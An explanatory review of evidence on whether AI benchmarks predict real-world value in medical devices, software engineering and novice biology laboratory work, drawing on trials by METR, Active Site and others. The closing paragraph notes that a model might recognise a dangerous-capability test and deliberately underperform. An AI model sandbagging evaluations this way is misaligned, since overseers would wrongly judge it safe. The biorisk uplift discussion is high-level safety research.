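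Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked 34 of the 1,357 devices cleared up to December 2025 to a registered trial, and three to a trial whose main outcome was something like death, serious illness or quality of life. They found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, which companies prepare for authorisation, so they could have missed trials that began later. They may also have overcounted prospective trials, because they describe all 34 as prospective while their own breakdown classes four as retrospective.

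It can be reasonable to require less evidence for a device than for a drug. If a company claims only that its software marks fractures as accurately as an older product, and a radiologist checks every image, archived images can provide much of the evidence. But a hospital shouldn't assume from this evidence that patients will benefit. Drug approvals don't always meet the higher standard either. Manyara and colleagues cite an analysis of US cancer drug approvals in which 37% of ordinary approvals and 56% of accelerated ones lacked strong evidence for the surrogate they relied on.

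Abulibdeh and colleagues propose requiring post-market trials with at least 2,000 participants and outcomes that matter to patients. That would be a big improvement, but many such trials would still be too small. If 10% of patients normally have a bad outcome, a trial with 1,000 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 6.5%. That is a reduction of about a third, and few diagnostic tools are likely to have so large an effect.

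### Updates and monitoring

Software often changes after approval. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a company submit its planned updates in advance, along with its methods for developing and testing them and an assessment of their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company doesn't need a new application for each update in it. Other changes may still need one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). Like preregistration, this makes the company choose its test before it knows how the new version will score. But it doesn't make the test itself stronger, and if the company plans to check each update on archived data, the evidence will still be retrospective.

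In *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025), a request for public comment, the FDA notes that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly with retrospective tests or static benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. By December 3, 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. That day, ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical equipment, announced an FDA contract to track AI devices in US hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data and publish the results.

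Better monitoring is needed because the existing system for reporting harm works poorly. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 summary reports that manufacturers of all kinds of devices sent to the FDA. Of these, 55% missed the 30-day deadline, and mistakes on the forms hid 11,902 adverse events. AI errors may be even harder to catch, because if the software and the radiologist both overlook a tumour, nobody may ever connect the later diagnosis with the software.

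In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots. These devices accept almost any input, so nobody can test every case. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the agency's idea of assessing them somewhat like doctors, first with benchmarks of knowledge and safe behaviour, then with evidence from real or realistic use. That evidence could range from archived patient data to a randomised trial. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

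The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a person who passes a medical exam usually has other abilities that the exam doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient has left something out. A model can pass without them, so the benchmark stage could establish less about a chatbot than the same exam does about a doctor. Much would then depend on how demanding the second stage was and whether monitoring caught the failures that stage missed.

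### Thousands of registered trials

Researchers are running far more AI trials than the device counts suggest. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (Rokach, July 2026) identified 8,532 AI studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US registry. Universities, hospitals and other nonprofits sponsored 83% of them, which may help explain why so few appear in companies' submissions to the FDA.

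Only 30.5% of the studies were randomised. 38% tested a system on existing data and 21% were silent trials, so the AI could not have affected anyone's care in 59% of these registered trials. The median study enrolled 193 people. A study of that size, split evenly into two groups, would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct diagnoses from 50% to about 70%, but would probably not detect a much smaller one.

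Rokach lists the "near-absence" of prospective evaluation for generative AI among the gaps in the field, but gives no count of generative systems. The closest figure is for studies of AI that processes clinical text, which rose from 36 in 2018 to 252 in 2025. Some of these studies must involve generative models, so it is hard to judge how rare such evaluation is. The categories are also rough, because language models did most of the sorting. There were 184 studies of AI that adjusts treatment semi-autonomously under one classification and six under another, and Rokach considers the higher figure more reliable.

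### What the drug comparison assumes

A tablet taken ten years after a trial contains the same drug as the tablets in the trial, but AI systems are "moving targets", as Rokach puts it, because developers retrain and update them. A research team can freeze its own software for the length of a trial. It may have less control if the software depends on a model that another company can change or withdraw.

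Drug approval applies to a defined use, usually a particular disease, dose and group of patients. Doctors can prescribe the drug for something else, but the trials that supported its approval don't show that it will work there. A general-purpose AI model isn't limited to a defined use. The same chatbot can draft a letter and advise someone with chest pain, and a trial of one use provides little evidence about the other.

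Finally, researchers need an outcome they can measure within a reasonable time. Deaths and infections are easy to count, but it is much less clear what to count when people use a model for general advice or for help thinking through a decision.

A product built on a general-purpose model can still meet these conditions reasonably well. Penda's tool in Kenya served one purpose in one network of clinics, and researchers could count how many treatments failed. A trial like that supports a claim about the tool, but not a similar claim about GPT-4o, the model behind it, which millions of people were using for other purposes.

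## Do coding benchmarks predict useful work?

Benchmarks should predict usefulness better in software than in medicine, because the test questions can be real work and a computer can check the answers. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a problem description and the code as it was before someone fixed it. It succeeds if its change makes a hidden set of failing tests pass without breaking anything that worked before.

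In early 2025, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of these problems on their own, according to METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. But in a randomised trial during the same period, experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use such models.

### METR's first trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial by METR. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers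 could use any AI tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), so a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 71 minutes with it. The developers had expected 46 minutes, and after the trial they still believed it took 48. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the trial's design, had predicted about 37 minutes.

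The 19% figure adjusts for task difficulty. The unadjusted difference was larger, at 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest (the correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6), so they seem to have misjudged AI's effect in particular, and a survey of them would have found a speed-up.

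Screen recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

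- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it when it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI's output was often unreliable.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The study had too few developers to give strong evidence for any single cause of the slowdown. The 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount to the rest, which is some evidence against inexperience with the tools as the cause. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings and say it is compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

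### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more people. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more), but both intervals include zero.

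METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to work without AI.

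A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the other five, saving 5 of the 20 hours, or 25%. If the developer keeps the first five out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, the trial will find no effect. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because it only makes the comparison fair for the tasks that remain in the trial.

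Some developers also dropped tasks after the coin toss, which is worse because it makes the comparison between working with and without AI unfair. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers gave up on the slowest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short. Time was also harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

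METR concludes that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the published data, reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This fits METR's explanation, since AI helped most on the tasks that developers would be most tempted to hold back. If half of the developers and tasks were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data, TFD estimates that the speed-up would be about 20%. This figure is only an illustration, because no analysis can recover the tasks that developers didn't submit.

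The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that developers who relied heavily on AI may have been less likely to join.

### Would the code be accepted?

A benchmark run ends when the tests finish. In a real project, a maintainer, someone responsible for the code, then reads the proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the project. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge AI-written changes.

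Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet from late 2025. 265 of the changes had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether good work was failing the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also showed them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. Acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it.

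These two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and that maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The 68% is uncertain because it is based on so few changes. If the true figure were anywhere between 55% and 80%, the adjusted gap would be between about 16 and 29 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact figure.

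Some rejections were about style, but in other cases the change did not solve the problem or broke something else, and the tests had missed it. METR's *Research Update*, a pilot study from August 2025, had found the same pattern on tasks from two projects in the first trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of attempts, but none of the 15 changes that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

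METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. On the other hand, METR made approval easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests. Newer models may do better, and it isn't clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. It seemed to widen by about 10 points a year, but this trend was not statistically significant at the 5% level and largely disappeared when METR counted only models that were the best of their time.

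### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

METR's review shows that the tests can be too lenient, but they can also be too strict. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138 problems.

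In one case, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description didn't mention that name. A model that fixed the problem correctly but chose another name would fail. In another case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.

The maintainers in METR's review found far fewer faults of this kind. They reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and would have accepted a change for only one of those problems. The two results don't necessarily conflict. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have faulty tests, and METR's maintainers may have rejected some working changes because of their style.

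OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

The audit makes very high scores hard to interpret. If 59.4% of the 138 problems are faulty, that is about 82 of the 500 in the benchmark. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 95.0%, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If Anthropic used all 500 problems, the model failed only 25, so it must have solved at least 57 of the faulty ones. The score alone doesn't show whether the model had seen the solutions in training, was good at guessing what the tests required, or faced some problems that were more solvable than OpenAI thought.

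OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best models at first solved about 23% of its public problems, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, but Fable 5 has since reached 80.3%.

### Grading code as a maintainer would

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to measure directly whether a maintainer would merge a model's code. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists what the change must do and marks some of these criteria as blockers, which a change must meet for them to merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

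Ordinary tests check some of the criteria. Others need different methods:

- To see whether the model's own tests are any good, the grader runs them on the old, faulty code, where they should fail.
- An automatic check looks for edits to parts of the project that the model had no reason to touch.
- A language model judges readability and style.

In one FrontierCode task, the model had to route all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of long warnings and printed the remaining lines directly. The program's output was correct, but if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the long ones would be split. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero. In practice, a maintainer might have pointed out the problem and received a corrected version within minutes. Like METR's review, FrontierCode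 measures how good a change is before anyone has commented on it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) describes the current version of the benchmark. It has larger tasks, more blockers and more criteria for things a careful programmer would do without being told, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, Grok 4.7 28.6% and Gemini 4 Argon 26.3%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of mergeable changes is at least as high as these scores, because a change that passes every blocker can still lose points for style.

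The scores depend heavily on how strict the criteria are. Kimi K3 scored 44.2% on the previous version of the benchmark and 17.7% on the new one, while Opus 5.5 fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. The top two models kept their places, but SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth. As with the two versions of ImageNet, the results are safer for comparing models than for estimating the share of real programming tasks a model can do.

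Cognition has a commercial interest in coding agents, and outsiders can't easily check the benchmark's tasks because the company keeps them private to prevent contamination. *FrontierCode 1.1*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's guide to benchmarks, rates the previous version "Not enough info". Even a perfect measure of mergeable code would not show how much time a developer saves, because that also depends on how long it takes to give instructions and check the result.

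### Trials in companies

Larger trials have found that AI helps. Cui and colleagues ran randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises the results as an average rise in output of 26% with an AI assistant. Junior developers accounted for most of the gain, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. The effect also varied between companies. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) gives increases in weekly pull requests (proposed changes) of 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture.

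Two smaller experiments used set tasks. Peng and colleagues asked 95 freelancers to build a simple web server, and those with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code, finished 55.8% faster. Paradis and colleagues found a 21% speed-up at Google, but according to *Echoes of AI* (2025), it was no longer statistically significant after they adjusted for the developers' skill and familiarity with the task.

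| Trial | Developers | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | One simple web server | 55.8% faster |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 employees of three companies | Their usual work | 26% more tasks completed |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced open-source developers | Tasks in projects they knew well | 19% more time per task |
| METR, late 2025 | 57 open-source developers | Tasks in a wider range of projects | 4% to 18% less time per task (unreliable) |

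The company trials found gains and METR's first trial did not, even though the company trials used older AI, so better tools can't explain the difference. The developers' experience is a more likely explanation. METR's developers had worked on their own code for years, and the senior developers in the company trials, who were in a similar position, also gained little. The tasks differed too. A simple web server is a common exercise with many examples online, whereas a change to a project with a million lines of code has to fit the existing code.

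The trials also measured different things. If developers complete 26% more tasks of the same size in the same number of hours, each task takes about 21% less time. But Becker and colleagues point out that AI can lead people to split their work into smaller pull requests, which raises the count without more work getting done. METR avoided this by having developers define their tasks before randomization.

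Counting pull requests can also miss extra work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. The data have no randomised control group, so AI may not be the only cause. Incidents are also rare, so a large percentage increase in them may matter less than it sounds.

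Studies of AI coding assistants are hard to compare because they often measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counts 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in this research, of which a typical study uses only five.

### Evidence from 2026

Tools have improved a great deal since these trials, and there is little experimental evidence on the newest ones. Much of the available evidence comes from people's own estimates. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. People may use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building a polished dashboard for data that a simple chart could show. Seven people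 answered ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overestimated.

Self-reports from inside AI companies are higher still. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said in October 2026 that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's research, considered these answers very weak evidence (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Both figures could be roughly right, because a researcher who writes code much faster still has to wait for experiments to finish. But the 1.9 estimate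 comes from benchmark scores, so it can't show whether such scores reflect useful work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot from November 2026 that gave everyone AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The newer model was clearly more useful for this task, but the design can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.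 The task also had a single measurable goal, like a benchmark problem, so the gain might be smaller on work whose quality is harder to judge.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a test closer to ordinary office work, in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two models with the highest scores on its index of benchmark results. This is evidence against letting the models do such work unsupervised, but they could still save an employee time if correcting their output is faster than doing the work from scratch.

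## Do biology benchmarks predict what novices can do in a laboratory?

So far, biology benchmarks have been poor predictors of what novices can do in a laboratory. By early 2025, language models were outscoring most biology experts on written tests about laboratory work, and governments and AI companies worried that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Two studies from February 2026 measured how much models help novices. On computer-based tasks, novices with models did far better than novices without them. In a real laboratory, very few people in either group finished the main tasks, though the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

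### Novices at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little or no laboratory experience problems from eight benchmarks relevant to biological weapons. In one condition, participants could use several leading models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the other, they could only search the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

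Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a gain of about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is probably an odds ratio. They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and the odds of a correct answer rose nearly fourfold, from 5/95 to 17/83. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. Expert virologists without models scored 22.2%.

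As in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, the models often did better alone than with a person. On a molecular biology benchmark, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This isn't good evidence that the novices added anything, because a few of them found the questions posted in full online.

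The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people worked on the written and multiple-choice benchmarks, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 typically did one coding task each. On one benchmark, a long virology problem, models gave no advantage (53.4% with them, 58.2% without). Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, which left less for a model to find. If so, some of the gain elsewhere may come from finding information faster. But this result is hard to interpret because the team also left out part of the instructions by mistake and the models refused some requests.

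### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers assigned 77 to use the internet and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were of the same generation as those in Zhang's study, so their age can't explain why the results differ. The models also ran without the companies' safety filters.

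From June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks resembled steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that can't reproduce on its own. Staff trained them in safety and gave them goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The scientists who judged their samples didn't know who had used a model.

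The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
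| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close (P = 0.059). That difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, with success rates of 80% and 63%. Excluding the others probably introduced little bias, because about the same number dropped out of each group (13 and 12). The bigger problem is that this was one of many comparisons, so the significant result may be due to chance.

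### What the null result rules out

The risk ratio for the core tasks was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without models, that interval is consistent with anywhere from 1.6% to 17% succeeding with them.

The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Five people succeeded in the internet group, so 13 people (17%) in the group with models would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if models had raised the true success rate to 17%, fewer than 13 people would have succeeded about half the time. The true rate would have had to be about 22%, more than three times the baseline, for the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

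Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. But the tasks were much harder than pilot tests and expert advisers had led them to expect. They later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Reliably detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 300 people per group.

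Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate for novices using mid-2025 models is unlikely to be above 13% under these conditions. The trial provides much weaker evidence about how many of those successes the models caused.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that AI has a related effect on each task, so the many successes on the easier tasks help to estimate the effect on the harder ones. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit is 85.5%. (This interval and the earlier one share an upper limit by coincidence.)

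Converting Zhang's odds ratio to a ratio of success rates, using the 5% baseline, gives an interval of about 2.4 to 5.3, which barely overlaps with the interval from the laboratory. This comparison is weaker evidence than a planned analysis, but it suggests that AI helped less in the laboratory than at the computer.

People with models also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues split the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a lucky start by a few people can put their group ahead at every step. In an analysis based on how far each person got, the probability of a benefit was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. With more than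 eight weeks, some of them might have completed more tasks, or they might have got stuck at the same final steps as everyone else.

### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a routine task with bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, a lead at least this large would still occur about one time in four. Staff also helped people who were stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

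Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that, because people vary too much, studies like theirs should record in detail where participants get stuck rather than aim for statistical significance. In early tests, for example, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none, a mistake that a written exam would probably miss. But without a large enough comparison group, nobody can tell whether a model's good advice outweighed its bad advice.

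The suggestion to let people attempt each part of a task, even if they failed the previous part, would also work in a large trial. In Active Site's trial, novices who couldn't grow cells weren't allowed to try producing a virus, so the trial provided less evidence about whether models help with virus production.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results before they were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Each ratio in the table is one median divided by the other.

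| | Success with internet only | Success with models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. With so few people per group, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Virologists greatly overestimated what novices can do, but they expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, and their predicted ratio of 1.3 is close to the later pooled estimate of 1.4.

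The forecasters as a whole were clearly wrong about how many novices would succeed with models. They were less clearly wrong about the models' effect, because their ratio of 2.3 lies within the trial's confidence interval.

After learning the results, the forecasters only slightly changed their estimates of the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly, but by their own count only 26 of the 65 who answered again did so, while 30 made no change and nine raised theirs.

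A small change seems reasonable. The question covered accidental leaks from laboratories, which have little to do with novices, and a deliberate attack also depends on whether anyone wants to attack. But the forecasters did consider such trials relevant. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without. They didn't expect that result, and predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. A trial of the same size would be very unlikely to detect either increase.

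### Newer models and better users

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models. The best evidence on how newer models would change the result is a reanalysis of the original trial by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looks at one part of the DNA task that people do at a computer, choosing materials and a method. In the original data, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but many of the 56 had also asked for wrong ones. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41% (12 of 29). Counting all 56 as having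 a workable plan had put the rate at 21% and made it look as if clumsy laboratory work had caused most of the failures.

Bad advice from the models explains part of this. Joe Torres, an author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and respond better to badly written prompts. A new trial could well find a larger benefit, at least for this task. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and better advice on planning wouldn't necessarily have helped them.

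Users could also get better at working with models. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. People who used the models more were not significantly better at growing cells, but this is weak evidence against the value of practice, since people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

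In other ways the trial was easier than making a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the steps into one project. The virus was also simpler to make than influenza. It isn't clear how these differences affect the estimate of uplift, because a model might be especially useful for the planning that the trial left out.

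Researchers also disagree about how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that it is a weak safeguard because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial gives them some support. Growing cells depends on practical skills that people usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of novices managed it with only the internet. But the low success rates on the other core tasks suggest that inexperience is a serious obstacle for most people.

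The UK government's AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. The institute also found that novices with access to models can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first result concerns written plans, so it is closer to Zhang's study than to Hong's. The second doesn't establish uplift by itself, since five people in Active Site's trial completed the core tasks without a model.

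### People who already have training

Novices may be the wrong people to study. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* suggests that the first people to cause harm with AI's help will probably be those who could almost have done it without AI. They would need less help than novices and be better at spotting wrong answers. But there are far more novices, so even a low success rate among them could matter.

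AI companies have tested whether models help trained biologists, but only with written plans, not laboratory work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published with the model, describes a 2026 trial with 33 participants. PhD-level biologists who planned for a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. In an earlier Anthropic trial, experts with Claude Opus 4.5 did about twice as well on a virus planning task as experts without it.

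These gains are larger than those in OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. In that trial, the model raised the accuracy of experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' answers by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. The tasks and scoring differed, so the trials don't show how much of the increase came from better models.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of whether AI helps experts in the laboratory. Such a trial would be difficult to run. Luca Righetti, who co-authored Active Site's trial, points out in a post for METR (2026) that experts are harder to recruit than novices. Success is also harder to define when the work is new than when it follows an established method.

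### Using benchmarks to rule out danger

SecureBio, which developed the Virology Capabilities Test, accepts that a high benchmark score doesn't show that a model can help someone in a laboratory, but argues that a low score is more informative. If a model can guide a novice through a task only when it can answer written questions about that task, then a model that fails the questions can be ruled out as a useful guide. In medical screening, too, a negative result can be reassuring even when many positive results are false alarms.

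But a low score could also mean that the testers used poor prompts, or that the model recognised the test and deliberately performed below its ability. SecureBio acknowledges both problems and adds that wrongly declaring a model safe would do far more harm than a false alarm.

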